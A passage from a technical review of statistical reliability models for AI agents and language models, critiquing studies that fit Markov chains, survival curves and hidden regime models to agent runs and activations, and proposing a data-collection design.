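The fitted chain gives the chance $R(d)$ that a run has succeeded by step $d$. This $R(d)$ rises with $d$, unlike the survival probability $R(n)$ used earlier, and $Q$ here contains probabilities per step, not rates. Let $e$ be the row vector that marks the starting state, and let $r$ hold the chance of moving to success from each working state. After $t$ steps, $eQ^t$ gives the chance of still working in each state, so the run succeeds on the next step with probability $eQ^tr$. Adding these up gives

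$R(d) = \sum_{t=0}^{d-1} eQ^t r = e\,(I-Q^d)(I-Q)^{-1}r.$

The matrix $(I-Q)^{-1}$ contains the expected number of visits to each state before the run ends.

For example, take an agent with two working states, normal work and retrying:

| From / to | Work | Retry | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Retry | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

A run that starts in normal work spends an average of 7.5 steps in that state and 2.5 steps retrying. Its chance of eventual success is $7.5 \times 0.08 + 2.5 \times 0.02 = 0.65$. The formula gives a 0.43 chance of success by step 10 and 0.57 by step 20. Retrying takes up a quarter of the steps but accounts for 57% of the failures.

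An analyst can also change an entry in the transition matrix and recompute the probability of eventual success. If the agent went from retrying back to work with probability 0.7 instead of 0.5, and retried again with probability 0.2, the probability of eventual success would rise to 0.68. This prediction assumes that the runs sent back to work would do as well there as other runs, which would be false if agents retry mostly on hard tasks.

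The same issue affects repeated runs. If every run independently has a 65% chance of success, three runs of a task all succeed with probability $0.65^3 = 0.27$, and at least one succeeds with probability 0.96. If half of the tasks have a 90% success rate and the other half 40%, the average is still 65%, but the two probabilities become 0.40 and 0.89. The TraceToChain paper suggests checking for such shared causes by comparing observed with predicted repeat success.

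### Intervals and tests of fit

TraceToChain gives two kinds of 95% interval for the transition probabilities. The first comes from a Dirichlet distribution, the standard Bayesian description of uncertainty about a set of probabilities that add up to 1. It treats every step as a separate observation. The second comes from a bootstrap that resamples whole runs, which preserves any dependence between steps in the same run. In the reported fits, both kinds of interval were typically about 0.1 wide, and some were over 0.3.

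Transition probabilities out of rarely visited states are especially uncertain. One "wait" state had an estimated 0.057 probability of moving to success at each step, with an interval from 0.007 to 0.153. These figures correspond to 27 visits, with one move to success. The default bootstrap keeps the original clusters, so it leaves out uncertainty about the clustering.

Two tests then check whether the chain describes the runs:

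- The first-passage test compares the predicted and observed numbers of steps to success, among successful runs. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.
- The AIC test asks whether the next state depends on the last two states instead of only the last one. It rejects the first-order chain if the second-order one has the lower AIC.

The developers tried both tests on 15 sets of simulated runs from second-order chains. The AIC test detected the second-order dependence in all 15 sets, and the first-passage test detected it in none. The first-passage test uses only the number of steps to success, which can have nearly the same distribution for chains of different orders. The combined procedure accepted all 30 sets simulated from first-order chains.

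The AIC test is much less likely to detect a persistent hidden regime, because it adds only one earlier step to the chain's memory. In 10,000 steps of the two-regime running example, with each step coded as an error or clean, a second-order chain would raise the log-likelihood by about 2.6 on average. AIC selects the second-order chain only if the gain is more than 2, so the test would detect the extra memory only about half the time.

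### Accurate curves for simulated runs

TraceToChain's main result is that, on data not used for fitting, its predicted curves $R(d)$ stayed within 0.053 of the observed ones. Across seven agent frameworks, the median of their largest errors was 0.048. With 200 runs for fitting and 200 for testing, chance alone would produce errors of about that size, so the procedure could hardly have done better.

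But all of these runs were simulated. For each framework, the developers generated 400 runs from a known absorbing chain, loosely modelled on MAST, a published classification of failures in multi-agent systems. They then added noise to the steps' vectors, with a standard deviation of 0.08 in each coordinate. The centres of different step types were about 1.4 apart, so clustering was easy. The result shows that the procedure can recover a Markov chain when there is one but, as the developers acknowledge, it is not evidence that real agents behave like one.

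They left real trajectories from SWE-bench (software repairs) and τ-bench (customer service conversations) for later work, because the steps' features first need stable definitions.

### Automata from real runs

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) used real runs in *Automata from Agent Traces*, taken from twelve public datasets of 184 to 8,337 trajectories each. Most of the datasets cover coding, web browsing, desktop software and customer service. They reduced the number of distinct commands by grouping them into categories. One of the largest reductions was for SWE-agent, a coding agent, from 175 raw commands to seven categories. Adding the message type to these categories gave 24 labels, which they call activities.

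Their method arranges all observed sequences in a tree and then merges all points that follow the same activity. It drops most transitions that occur only once. The result is an automaton, a diagram of which activities can follow which, with one state per activity plus a starting state. The twelve automata have between 7 and 43 states. With transition probabilities added, each is essentially a first-order Markov chain, in which the next activity depends only on the last one.

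That chain predicts the next activity quite well. For SWE-agent, the uncertainty about the next activity is 2.16 bits without context, 1.06 bits given the last activity, and 0.80 bits given the last two. Over the dataset's roughly 110,000 steps, the drop from 1.06 to 0.80 bits would raise the log-likelihood by about 20,000, more than the 12,700 or so extra parameters of a second-order chain with 24 activities. So these runs would probably fail TraceToChain's AIC test.

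#### Flagging failing runs early

Cho and colleagues also built a monitor that flags a SWE-agent run that keeps returning to earlier states and has visited a minimum number of different ones. On average, it flags a run 32% of the way through. Of the runs it flags, 85.9% fail, and it catches 95.5% of all failures. These two figures combine to give an F1 score of 0.904.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because 84.3% of the runs in the dataset fail and flagging every run would score 0.914. The reported figures also imply that the monitor flags about five in six of the runs that would have succeeded, so stopping every flagged run would lose most of the successes.

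A fairer measure is the AUROC, the chance that a random failing run gets a higher risk score than a random successful one, where guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC is 0.66 a quarter of the way through SWE-agent's runs and about 0.80 for complete runs. In a separate comparison on complete runs, a score based only on transition probabilities reached 0.63, compared with 0.81 when the features included message lengths and error rates in each state. Much of the information about failure is therefore in what happens during an activity, which the order of activities doesn't capture.

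The warning signs also vary between settings. Failing SWE-agent runs loop back about twice as often as successful ones, but in WebArena, a set of web tasks, successful runs loop back more often than failing ones.

#### Structure from the tools and tasks

In the study, the structure of the automaton depended more on the tools and tasks than on the model. Four language models from 2025 did the same tasks in a customer service benchmark, and automata built from one model's runs covered 96% to 99% of the other models' steps on average. A single automaton built from all four models' runs could reproduce each model's runs completely, but this is weaker evidence because the result is almost guaranteed when the automaton includes nearly every transition that any of the models made.

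This makes sense because a tool's result has to follow a tool call, whichever model made it. But Cho and colleagues note that the models differed in their transition probabilities, and reliability depends on those. So an analyst could probably reuse the list of states for a new model but would have to estimate that model's failure rates separately.

### Do runs drift or fail suddenly?

Comparisons between failed and successful runs often mix hard tasks with easy ones. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) avoids this by comparing runs of the same model on the same task. The data come from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times each, using tools such as email, calendars and databases. Of the 2,286 complete sets of three runs, 515 included both a success and a failure.

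For each task, Lee defined a canonical set $C$ of tools that more than half of the successful runs used, leaving out runs by models of the same family as the one being tested. If a run used the set of tools $T$, its adherence is the overlap

$A = \dfrac{|T \cap C|}{|T \cup C|}.$

Successful runs had an adherence 0.060 higher than failed ones on average, with a 95% interval from 0.043 to 0.077. A separate analysis of unfinished runs found a smaller gap at the end, which had built up slowly:

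| Share of the run completed | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in adherence | −0.002 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| p-value | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.043 | below 0.0001 |

Lee concludes that agents drift gradually away from the canonical path, and that no single early mistake decides the outcome. However, the measure makes early deviations look small. Suppose a task has eight canonical tools. After a run has used two of them, one extra tool lowers its adherence from 0.25 to 0.22. After it has used all eight, the same extra tool lowers it from 1 to 0.89, four times as much. An early deviation can therefore produce a gap that grows later. Failed runs may also score lower at the end because they stopped before using some of the tools.

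Lee's other evidence is that deviations tend to follow each other. A call to a non-canonical tool is 22.7 percentage points more likely after another non-canonical call than after a canonical one, compared with a baseline of 18.1%. The dependence is clear but brief. If only the last call matters, the increase falls to about 5 points after two calls and 1 point after three, and a spell of non-canonical calls lasts fewer than two calls on average. The dependence could also come from ordinary work that needs the same unusual tool several times in a row.

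Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs with the lowest adherence, three quarters of the way through, would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. This estimate hasn't been tested experimentally, and it assumes that restarted runs reach the adherence of successful ones. Some ordinary restarts would fail too. Across the sets with mixed outcomes, 49% of runs succeed, so a gain of 4 or 5 points seems more realistic than 8.8. Lee proposes testing this by copying runs at the 75% point and steering only some of the copies back to the canonical tools.

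Cho and colleagues classify 97% of SWE-agent's failures as sudden, but this is weak evidence against the gradual account. They looked for a gradual fall in how well the automaton reproduces a run, and it reproduces almost every run nearly perfectly, including the failures, so the measure has little room to fall. They also found that failed and successful runs start to differ after 8.7% of their length, but those runs cover different tasks, and hard tasks may look different from the beginning.

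### Survival over twenty steps

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) used a much simpler task, modelled on the marshmallow test for children, in which the failure rate at each step is easy to measure. At each of 20 steps, the agent either waits or takes one marshmallow, which ends the run. If it waits until the end, it gets two. Eight models, mostly small or older, completed 84,540 runs in total. The experimenters varied the agent's persona, whether it could see what other agents did, and whether it had to question itself before deciding.

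They estimated survival with the Kaplan–Meier method, which multiplies together the shares of remaining runs that continue at each step. They also fitted a model of the failure rate,

$\log\dfrac{h_i(t)}{1-h_i(t)} = \alpha_t + X_i\beta,$

in which $\alpha_t$ lets the rate change freely from step to step and $X_i$ describes the model and the conditions of run $i$.

In 14,025 runs (16.6%), the agent took the marshmallow early, often at the first opportunity. Bogdanov and colleagues report a median of about 17 steps for these runs, which can't be right because their other figures imply an average of under five. They describe three shapes of failure rate: nearly flat, high only at the start, and high at the start with a second rise near the end. The classification isn't very firm, since they put Qwen3-235B under the first shape in one place and the second in another.

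Personas had by far the largest effects. Playing a child multiplied the odds of giving in at each step by 8.65 compared with playing an adult, and playing a senior multiplied them by 5.6. If an "adult" gave in with probability 0.005 per step, 90% of "adult" runs would last all 20 steps without giving in, compared with 43% of "child" runs. Seeing other agents' choices made almost no difference, and compulsory self-questioning raised the odds by 10%.

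The personas are a source of frailty, so pooling them can make the failure rate fall even if each persona's rate is constant. The regression adjusts for persona, but it assumes that each persona has the same effect on the odds at every step, while the plotted curves show larger effects at the start. The late rise in two models is more informative because a mixture of constant rates can't produce it. The rise may still be a response to elapsed time, since the prompt tells the agent how many minutes have passed.

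The stated reasons also changed over time. Early on, 43% of the agents that gave in cited impulse or craving, while late in the task the most common reason was that they had weighed the costs and benefits. Bogdanov and colleagues sensibly treat these explanations as text and don't assume they describe the real causes.

### An activity is not a regime

A Markov chain fitted to visible steps is useful for estimating, for example, how often editing leads to failure or how many retries a successful run needs. But the chain's states may not be regimes, because regimes persist across steps. In SWE-agent's automaton, no activity follows itself, so each state lasts exactly one step. An agent that spent 50 steps in a bad regime would go through the same cycle of searching, editing and testing as in a good one, but with more errors.

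The chain could then miss the regimes completely. Suppose the agent in the running example alternates between editing and testing in both regimes. Both activities would have an error rate of 0.0068, the overall average, although the true rate is 0.002 in one regime and 0.05 in the other.

Cho and colleagues report that in SWE-smith, another set of coding runs, the editing tool's error rate was 0.31 in failed runs and 0.12 in successful ones. The error rate therefore doesn't depend on the activity alone. The difference could come from harder tasks, from the editing errors themselves causing the failures, or from a hidden regime that lasts through several activities.

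## Hidden-state models fitted to language models

Researchers can use a hidden Markov model to look for regimes that don't show up in a chain of visible steps. They have fitted hidden-state models to language models' sequences of right and wrong answers, and to activations, the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text.

### One conversation made of many tasks

*Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) fitted a hidden Markov model to the answers of two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Each model went through two sessions. In the reasoning session, it answered yes/no questions from the BoolQ benchmark and then reading-comprehension questions from RACE-H. In the coding session, it worked on data science problems from DS-1000 and then Python problems from MBPP.

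Each session was one continuous conversation, so the model's context included all earlier tasks and answers when it started a new task. An automatic check marked every answer right or wrong, and the session continued after errors.

The regime $S_t$ can change after every task. The chance of success depends on the regime $s$ and on the benchmark $j$ that the task comes from:

$P(\text{success at task } t \mid S_t = s,\ j_t = j) = \theta_{js}.$

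All the $\theta_{js}$ in a session share a prior distribution whose mean and spread the model also estimates. This pulls estimates based on few tasks towards the session's average. The researchers used Bayesian sampling and kept 5,000 sets of parameters.

From each set they calculated the chance that the next $n$ tasks all succeed, again using the survival formula $\delta(DP)^n\mathbf{1}$. They averaged each regime's success rate over the benchmarks according to the operational profile. For $n = 20$, the average estimates were 0.130 and 0.146 for the two models.

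### Three regimes for Claude

For Claude's reasoning session they settled on three regimes. The last two columns follow from the transition matrix:

| Regime | Success rate | Chance of staying for the next task | Average spell | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.978 | 45 tasks | 50% |
| 2 | 0.162 | 0.939 | 16 tasks | 23% |
| 3 | 0.660 | 0.952 | 21 tasks | 28% |

Based on these figures, Claude would get nearly every task right for a while, then fail five out of six tasks over a stretch of about 16 tasks.

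But these figures seem inconsistent. The three success rates average 69% when weighted by the long-run shares. The estimated chance of success on the next task was 89%, and it didn't change when the researchers shuffled the order of the tasks, so the overall success rate must have been close to 89%. Claude would have to spend roughly 80% or more of its tasks in regime 1 to average that. A short session needn't match the long-run shares, but this gap is large.

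One possible cause is label switching. The model distinguishes regime 1 from regime 2 only by their estimated parameters, so a sampler can swap the two partway through, and averaging over all the samples then mixes them. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues don't say how they dealt with this. They also don't report how strong a prior they put on the transition matrix, which matters if two of the regimes cover few tasks.

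Another problem is that the model gives each regime an equal chance at the start of a session. This has little effect on the fit to a long session, as the researchers note, but the model also uses these equal chances to predict new sessions. With the rates in the table, it predicts that Claude would get the first task of a new conversation right only 59% of the time.

### How strong is the evidence?

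To choose the number of regimes, the researchers fitted models to the first 70% of each session and computed the log of the probability that each model gave to the outcomes in the last 30%. A higher score is better:

| Session | One regime | Three regimes | Better model, and by what ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning | −72.427 | −72.215 | Three regimes, 1.2 to 1 |
| Claude, coding | −21.539 | −23.047 | One regime, 4.5 to 1 |
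| GPT-5.2, reasoning | −70.203 | −70.379 | One regime, 1.2 to 1 |
| GPT-5.2, coding | −25.633 | −25.363 | Three regimes, 1.3 to 1 |

The gain of 0.212 for Claude's reasoning session means that the held-out answers were only about 1.2 times as probable with three regimes as with one, which is almost no evidence for three regimes. Over the four sessions combined, the held-out answers were about three times as probable with one regime throughout as with three.

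The researchers stopped at three regimes because a fourth added almost nothing, though the same argument could have justified stopping at one. They say that three shouldn't be read as the true number.

If the regimes in the table were real, the gain could easily have been much larger. The paper doesn't give the length of the sessions, but at a success rate near 90%, a score of −72 corresponds to roughly 220 held-out tasks. By a rough calculation, a single average spell in regime 2 among those tasks would have raised the score by more than 10 if the model had learned the regime from the first 70% of the session. So the held-out tasks probably contained no such spell.

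Three regimes are also harder to identify than two from successes and failures alone, as Allman and colleagues showed.

### Shuffled tasks and simulated answers

The main conclusion of Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues is that ignoring dependence between answers makes reliability estimates overconfident. They see a sign of this in Claude's results, where a model that treats answers as independent gave a narrower interval for reliability than the hidden Markov model did. Their conclusion is right in principle, because clustered errors carry less information about the average rate than independent ones do. But it is unclear whether clustering caused the wider interval in this case.

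The researchers' shuffling test suggests that spells did not widen the interval. They shuffled the tasks, keeping each with its outcome, and refitted the three-regime model. A full shuffle destroys any spells, so if spells had widened the interval, it should have narrowed. Instead, its width rose from 0.218 to 0.228. Shuffling in blocks gave 0.205. Elsewhere, the paper reports a width of 0.203 for what appears to be the original case, so differences of this size probably mean little.

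They also fitted the models to simulated answers, one set from a process with persistent regimes and one from a process with independent outcomes:

| Simulated answers | Model | Error in estimated reliability | Width of 95% interval | Held-out log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent regimes | Hidden Markov | 0.0006 | 0.162 | −716.73 |
| Persistent regimes | Independent | 0.0075 | 0.024 | −737.65 |
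| Independent | Hidden Markov | 0.0217 | 0.146 | −718.23 |
| Independent | Independent | 0.0080 | 0.026 | −717.93 |

The log scores correctly distinguished data with regimes from data without them. When regimes existed, the hidden Markov model scored 20.9 higher than the other model, which means it made the held-out data about a billion times as probable. When there were no regimes, the two models' scores differed by 0.30, which the researchers call nearly identical. On Claude's real answers, the hidden Markov model's gain was smaller than 0.30.

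The intervals are less encouraging, because the hidden Markov model's interval was about six times as wide as the independent model's even when the answers were independent. A wide interval therefore doesn't indicate whether regimes exist. The hidden Markov model also had the larger error on independent answers, 0.0217 compared with 0.0080. On the answers with regimes, the independent model's estimate was off by 0.0075, which is less than half the width of its interval. If that interval was roughly symmetric, it contained the true reliability, and the test doesn't show that the independent model was overconfident.

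The hidden Markov model's error of 0.0006 must owe a lot to luck, because an interval 0.162 wide implies typical errors of around 0.04. The paper reports no repeated simulations.

### Context or hard questions?

If better data showed spells of failure, they could come from the conversation, for instance because earlier mistakes stay in the context, or from a stretch of hard questions. The study doesn't include the control that would help distinguish these causes, which is to give the model the same tasks in fresh conversations. The shuffling test can't replace that control because it only reorders answers the model has already given.

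Hard questions are a realistic alternative explanation here, because the study's model has separate success rates for each benchmark but no measure of question difficulty within a benchmark. Neighbouring tasks can also be alike. In the paper's excerpt from a coding session, the second and third tasks both concern connected regions in an image.

The paper includes a table of rival models, such as one in which the last outcome directly affects the next and one in which performance changes abruptly at a few points. The researchers explain why they prefer hidden regimes, but they don't fit the rival models to their data.

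The researchers call the study a proof of concept and say that it is no direct evidence of context building up in real use. They note that real users switch between subjects and react to the answers they get, while the study models each domain separately and assumes that the choice of tasks doesn't depend on the regime. The transition probabilities also stay the same throughout a session, so the model can't represent a conversation that deteriorates with length. The estimates also depend on the operational profile. Giving RACE-H 90% of the weight widened the interval for Claude's reasoning from about 0.20 to 0.27. The researchers want to use real interaction records next.

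### Regimes in a model's activations

Activations provide thousands of numbers at every step, whereas marking an answer right or wrong provides a single bit. The extra data makes regimes much easier to tell apart statistically, but those regimes may be unrelated to errors.

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, studied eight language models as they reasoned in writing through benchmark questions. They recorded the activations of the last layer at the end of each sentence and compressed them to 40 numbers, which kept about half of the variance. They then fitted a switching linear model. Leaving out details of the compression, it has the form

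$z_{t+1} = A_{S_t} z_t + b_{S_t} + \varepsilon_t,$

where $z_t$ is the compressed activation after sentence $t$. This is Hamilton's regime-switching regression with a list of numbers in place of a single one. Each regime has its own rule for how the activations move from one sentence to the next.

A single linear rule left errors that fell into several clumps, which suggested more than one regime. Information criteria favoured four. On held-out data, the four-regime model accounted for 74% of the variance in the next activation, compared with 58% for a one-regime model with the same compression. (Elsewhere in the paper, the figure for four regimes is 68%.)

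That is good evidence against a single linear rule but weaker evidence that regimes persist. The data contain about 9,800 reasoning traces with 40,000 transitions between sentences, or about four per trace, so long spells in one regime would be hard to observe. Carson and Reisizadeh also don't compare their model with one that draws the regime independently at each sentence, a comparison also missing from the study of Indiana roads. They computed the regime probabilities with the forward–backward algorithm, so the predictions may have used the activation they were meant to predict.

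The fitted rules are largely specific to one language model. A version fitted to Llama-2-70B on grade-school mathematics explained 73% of the variance on those questions and 65% on a different set. It explained 48% when another model, Mistral-7B, answered the original questions.

Carson and Reisizadeh suggest that the four regimes might include breaking a problem down, putting an answer together and getting stuck in a failure loop, but they don't check these labels against whether the reasoning was correct. In a second experiment, they slipped misinformation into the prompts of two language models over about 50 sentences and regularly asked each model whether it believed the false claim. Most traces ended with the model firmly believing or firmly rejecting the claim. A three-regime model predicted which correctly 88% of the time for Llama-2-70B and 85% for Gemma-7B, compared with 68% and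 65% for a neural network. The paper's text and table disagree about the results of the simpler methods. The experiment shows that activations can help predict one kind of failure, but the experimenters caused that failure on purpose, so the results don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

### Base models and reasoning models

*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (Harrasse, Lan and colleagues, 2026) used a similar switching model to study what changes when developers train a language model to reason at length. The study compared four base models with versions trained for reasoning, on three sets of mathematics problems and one of general knowledge.

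They also took one activation per sentence, but compressed it with a neural network called CEBRA, which learns to place neighbouring sentences close together. They fitted the switching model with expectation–maximisation and chose the number of regimes with BIC. The effective number of regimes in the table gives less weight to regimes that the model rarely uses:

| Model pair | Effective regimes, base → reasoning | Chance of staying, base → reasoning |
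|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 4.6 → 4.7 | 0.70 → 0.82 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 2.6 → 5.3 | 0.78 → 0.79 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 3.0 → 5.8 | 0.78 → 0.77 |
| Qwen and QwQ, 32 billion | 5.3 → 5.6 | 0.74 → 0.79 |

If the chance of staying in a state is about 0.8, a spell in that state lasts around five sentences on average. Persistence rose clearly in two of the pairs and hardly changed in the other two, so this table doesn't fully support the paper's title. Harrasse and colleagues describe the result as a broad reorganisation and say persistence doesn't rise uniformly.

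In all four pairs, the reasoning model's transition matrix is further from random switching, which they consider their most consistent finding. When regimes mostly persist, this distance is roughly the chance of staying in the same regime minus 1/K, where K is the number of regimes. That formula reproduces all eight of their values to within 0.02 when applied to the unrounded averages. The distance therefore adds little to the two measures already in the table.

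The number of regimes is also doubtful. Reasoning models usually write more sentences per problem, and BIC is more likely to select a model with a false extra regime when the record is longer. Harrasse and colleagues also prove that splitting a real regime into copies that fit equally well can make the regime look less persistent than it is.

A comparison with a fixed number of regimes avoids both problems. The paper makes one with five regimes, using only mathematics problems that both versions of a model had solved, so differences in accuracy can't explain the result. The average spell rose from 2.2 to 4.7 sentences for the smallest Qwen model and from 2.9 to 8.7 for the 14-billion-parameter one. This is the paper's best evidence that training for reasoning makes regimes last longer.

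### Shuffled sentences and swapped regimes

To test whether the regimes depend on the order of the reasoning, Harrasse and colleagues shuffled the sentences within each trace and refitted the switching model. For the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on grade-school problems, the average spell in a regime fell from 8.0 sentences to 3.0. Before shuffling, the switching model predicted the next activation slightly better than a single linear rule did, but after shuffling it did worse in all 12 combinations of model, version and problem set that they list.

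Training on neighbouring sentences could have created some of the persistence, so CEBRA was also trained on random pairs of sentences from the same trace. The reasoning models were still more likely to stay in the same state in all 12 comparisons.

These controls rule out regimes that are just a fixed set of sentence types in no particular order. They don't rule out a smooth drift in activations from reading the problem to stating the answer, because shuffling would destroy that pattern too. The gains over a single linear rule were also modest, between 0.04 and 0.12 in the share of variance explained. In all six pairs listed, the gains were smaller for the reasoning model than for its base model, which is the opposite of what one would expect if training made the regimes more distinct.

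The state-swap test kept each regime's fitted rule but randomly assigned the rules to the wrong regimes. Predictions became much worse for every model and problem set, especially in later layers. This was almost guaranteed, because the algorithm had fitted each rule to the sentences in its own regime. Predictions would also get worse if a smooth curve were cut into five pieces, a line fitted to each, and the lines swapped. The test shows that the regimes have different rules, but it doesn't change anything inside the language model.

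In another experiment, Harrasse and colleagues intervened on a base model. Every 20 tokens (pieces of words), they nudged its activations towards the regime that its reasoning version would probably enter next. They used problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With the nudges, it solved between 22% and 60% of these problems at least once in eight new attempts.

But the problems were chosen because the model had failed them, and some of those failures were bad luck. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem fails eight times in a row 43% of the time, and then has a 57% chance of solving it within the next eight attempts, even without nudges. The paper reports neither new attempts without nudges nor attempts with random nudges of the same size, so we can't tell how much the regimes contributed.

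### Dropping attempts that start badly

Harrasse and colleagues' most practical result is a method for abandoning attempts that look likely to fail. They gave each regime a utility based on whether traces that passed through it ended in correct answers. A trace's "detour score" is the share of its sentences that fall in regimes with negative utility.

The method, PrefixGuard, starts four attempts at a problem and stops each after a quarter of its token budget. It rates them on the detour score and three other measures, continues the best one, adds new attempts and picks a final answer with another fixed score. The baseline, self-consistency, generates several answers and takes the most common one.

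PrefixGuard was more accurate in 11 of 12 combinations of model and problem set, by 4.5 percentage points on average over all 12. If both methods were equally good and the combinations independent, the probability of PrefixGuard doing better in at least 11 would be about 0.3%. So the method as a whole probably helps.

The individual gains are much less certain. The tests used only hard problems, with 18 to 50 in each combination, and several gains are smaller than the variation between runs. The largest gain, 12.5 points, is over a baseline with a standard deviation of 21.7 points. Some figures also don't match the stated sample sizes. With the 14-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems, PrefixGuard scored 91.7% in every run. That is impossible with 18 problems, because 16 correct answers give 88.9% and 17 give 94.4%.

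It's also unclear whether the regimes produce the gain. PrefixGuard combines several scores with fresh attempts and its own way of choosing the answer, and the paper includes no version without the regimes. A simpler rule, such as one based on the length of each attempt, might do as well.

### The missing error rates

A reliability model needs the chance of an error in each regime, and neither study of activations provides it. Carson and Reisizadeh trained their model to describe how activations move, and they say it isn't meant to predict answers. The utilities in Harrasse and colleagues' model come closer, but they describe how whole traces end, and the paper doesn't report their values.

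A utility of this kind can't be used as an error rate. Suppose a model makes a mistake in its third sentence and spends the next ten checking its work without finding the mistake. Those ten sentences belong to a trace that ends in a wrong answer, so they lower the utility of the regime they fall in, although the mistake happened before the model entered it. This could well happen here, because expressions of uncertainty and self-checking were concentrated in one or two regimes in all three models that Harrasse and colleagues examined for this pattern. To estimate error rates, someone would have to mark each sentence as sound or mistaken and count the new mistakes in each regime.

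## A design for fitting regime models to agent runs

To get a trustworthy error rate for each regime, a researcher would have to plan the data collection around that aim. The plan proposed below combines methods already described, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

### The runs to collect

The design uses 40 tasks, each run five times for 100 steps, which gives 200 runs and 20,000 steps. Runs have to continue after an error, and someone other than the agent has to mark each new mistake. Most existing labels are unsuitable because they mark only one decisive error per failed run. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) follows that convention because data with finer definitions of error is lacking, although it notes that small errors may add up in practice.

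Repeated runs of each task are essential because tasks differ so much in difficulty. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent eight times on each of 150 software tasks, and 68% of the runs succeeded. If the tasks had been equally hard, the agent would have passed all eight runs on about seven of them. It did so on 77, and it failed all eight on another 28.

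Each of the five batches should contain one run of each of the 40 tasks, so that server problems during a batch affect every task equally. In METR's data, Zhao found no sign that runs in the same batch agree more often than runs in different batches. But the test was weak. In simulations, it detected a true excess correlation of 0.1 at most 13% of the time. The design should also fix the number of runs per task in advance and keep tasks that the agent always passes or always fails. In one of Zhao's examples, dropping the tasks that all models or no models solve moves an estimate from its true value of 1 to 1.69.

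For each step, the log should include the context length, any tool failure, the time taken, the number of steps left and the exact model version. In each batch, half of the tasks start with an empty context, and the other half run in conversations of four, in random order. The halves swap in the next batch. Comparing them helps separate the effects of accumulated context from those of hard tasks.

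A few extra runs could include planted errors, such as a wrong value in a file the agent is editing. Zhao suggests injecting errors into tasks of several lengths. Planted errors would allow a comparison that a record of successes and errors can't provide. Because the experimenter chooses the step at random, a planted error is independent of the agent's regime, so any rise in the error rate afterwards must come from the error itself.

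### A ladder of models

Each model in this table keeps the terms of the one above it. The middle column gives the log-odds of an error at step $t$ of a run of task $i$:

| Model | Log-odds of an error | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | $a$ | – |
| Task frailty | $a + u_i$ | Some tasks are harder than others |
| Last outcome | $a + u_i + c\,y_{t-1}$ | An error changes the risk at the next step |
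| Drift | $a + u_i + c\,y_{t-1} + d\,x_t$ | The risk changes with the step number or context length $x_t$ |
| Hidden regimes | $a_{S_t} + u_i + c\,y_{t-1} + d\,x_t$ | The risk depends on a persistent hidden regime |
| Free dwell times | The same | Spells in a regime can have any distribution of lengths |

Here $y_{t-1}$ is 1 if the previous step was an error and 0 otherwise. The slope $d$ may also vary from run to run, which makes drift a stronger alternative to regime switching.

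To compare the models, the analyst divides the tasks into five groups of eight, fits every model to four groups and computes the log-probability of all the runs in the fifth, repeating this until each group has been held out once. All runs of a task stay in the same group, because otherwise a model could learn the task's difficulty from some runs and use it to predict the others. The analyst then compares two models' log-probabilities on each task to see whether a gain is spread over many tasks or comes from one or two.

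To guard against false regimes, the analyst also simulates a hundred data sets from the best model without regimes, fits every model in the ladder to each, and counts how often the regime model outperforms the models without regimes by at least as much as it did on the real data. Unlike BIC, this check accounts for the particular tasks, run lengths and number of errors.

### The likelihood

The regime model's likelihood is an extension of the matrix product used for hidden Markov models. It needs a task effect and a way to handle the end of a run. For run $r$ of task $i$, with $n$ recorded steps,

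$L_{ir}(u) = \delta\left[\prod_{t=1}^{n-1} B_t\,(I-H)\,P\right] B_n\,C\,\mathbf{1}.$

The diagonal matrix $B_t$ holds the probability of the outcome at step $t$ in each regime, given the task effect $u$. The matrix $H$ is also diagonal and holds the probability in each regime that the agent ends the run at that step, for example by submitting its work. The last factor $C$ is $H$ if the agent ended the run and $I-H$ if the step limit ended it. A run ended by the step limit is censored, and we know only that the agent hadn't finished.

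Each task then contributes an average over its unknown difficulty:

$L = \prod_i \int \Big[\prod_r L_{ir}(u)\Big]\,\phi(u)\,du,$

where $\phi$ is a normal density with mean zero and a variance estimated from the data. The product over runs is inside the integral because all five runs share the same $u$. An integral around each run separately would treat them as runs of five different tasks and waste the repetition.

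Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues fixed $\delta$ in advance, but with 200 runs the analyst can estimate it. $\delta$ can have one value for runs that begin with an empty context and another for runs that follow another task. A difference between the two values would measure how far a bad spell carries over into the next task.

### What 200 runs can show

Suppose the agent behaves like the running example, with error rates of 0.002 in the good regime and 0.05 in the bad one, and every run lasts 100 steps. The 20,000 steps then contain about 136 errors, 100 of them in the bad regime. The process enters the bad regime about 180 times, but only about 67 of these spells contain an error, and about 22 contain two or more.

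This is enough to detect the regimes. The two-regime model gains about 19 in log-likelihood over a constant rate, more than the 14.9 needed to select it by BIC. Dependence on the last outcome accounts for about 4 of the 19 and task frailty for about 2, leaving roughly 13 as evidence for regimes. If each of 200 tasks were run only once, frailty could account for about 7, because a run with several errors would look like a hard task. These gains are all averages, and in a single data set the total could easily be 8 higher or lower.

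Estimating the parameters is harder. If the analyst could see the regimes, the 95% interval for the bad regime's error rate would be about 0.04 to 0.06. Because the regimes are hidden, the interval will be wider, and the only good way to find out how much wider is to simulate the design before running it.

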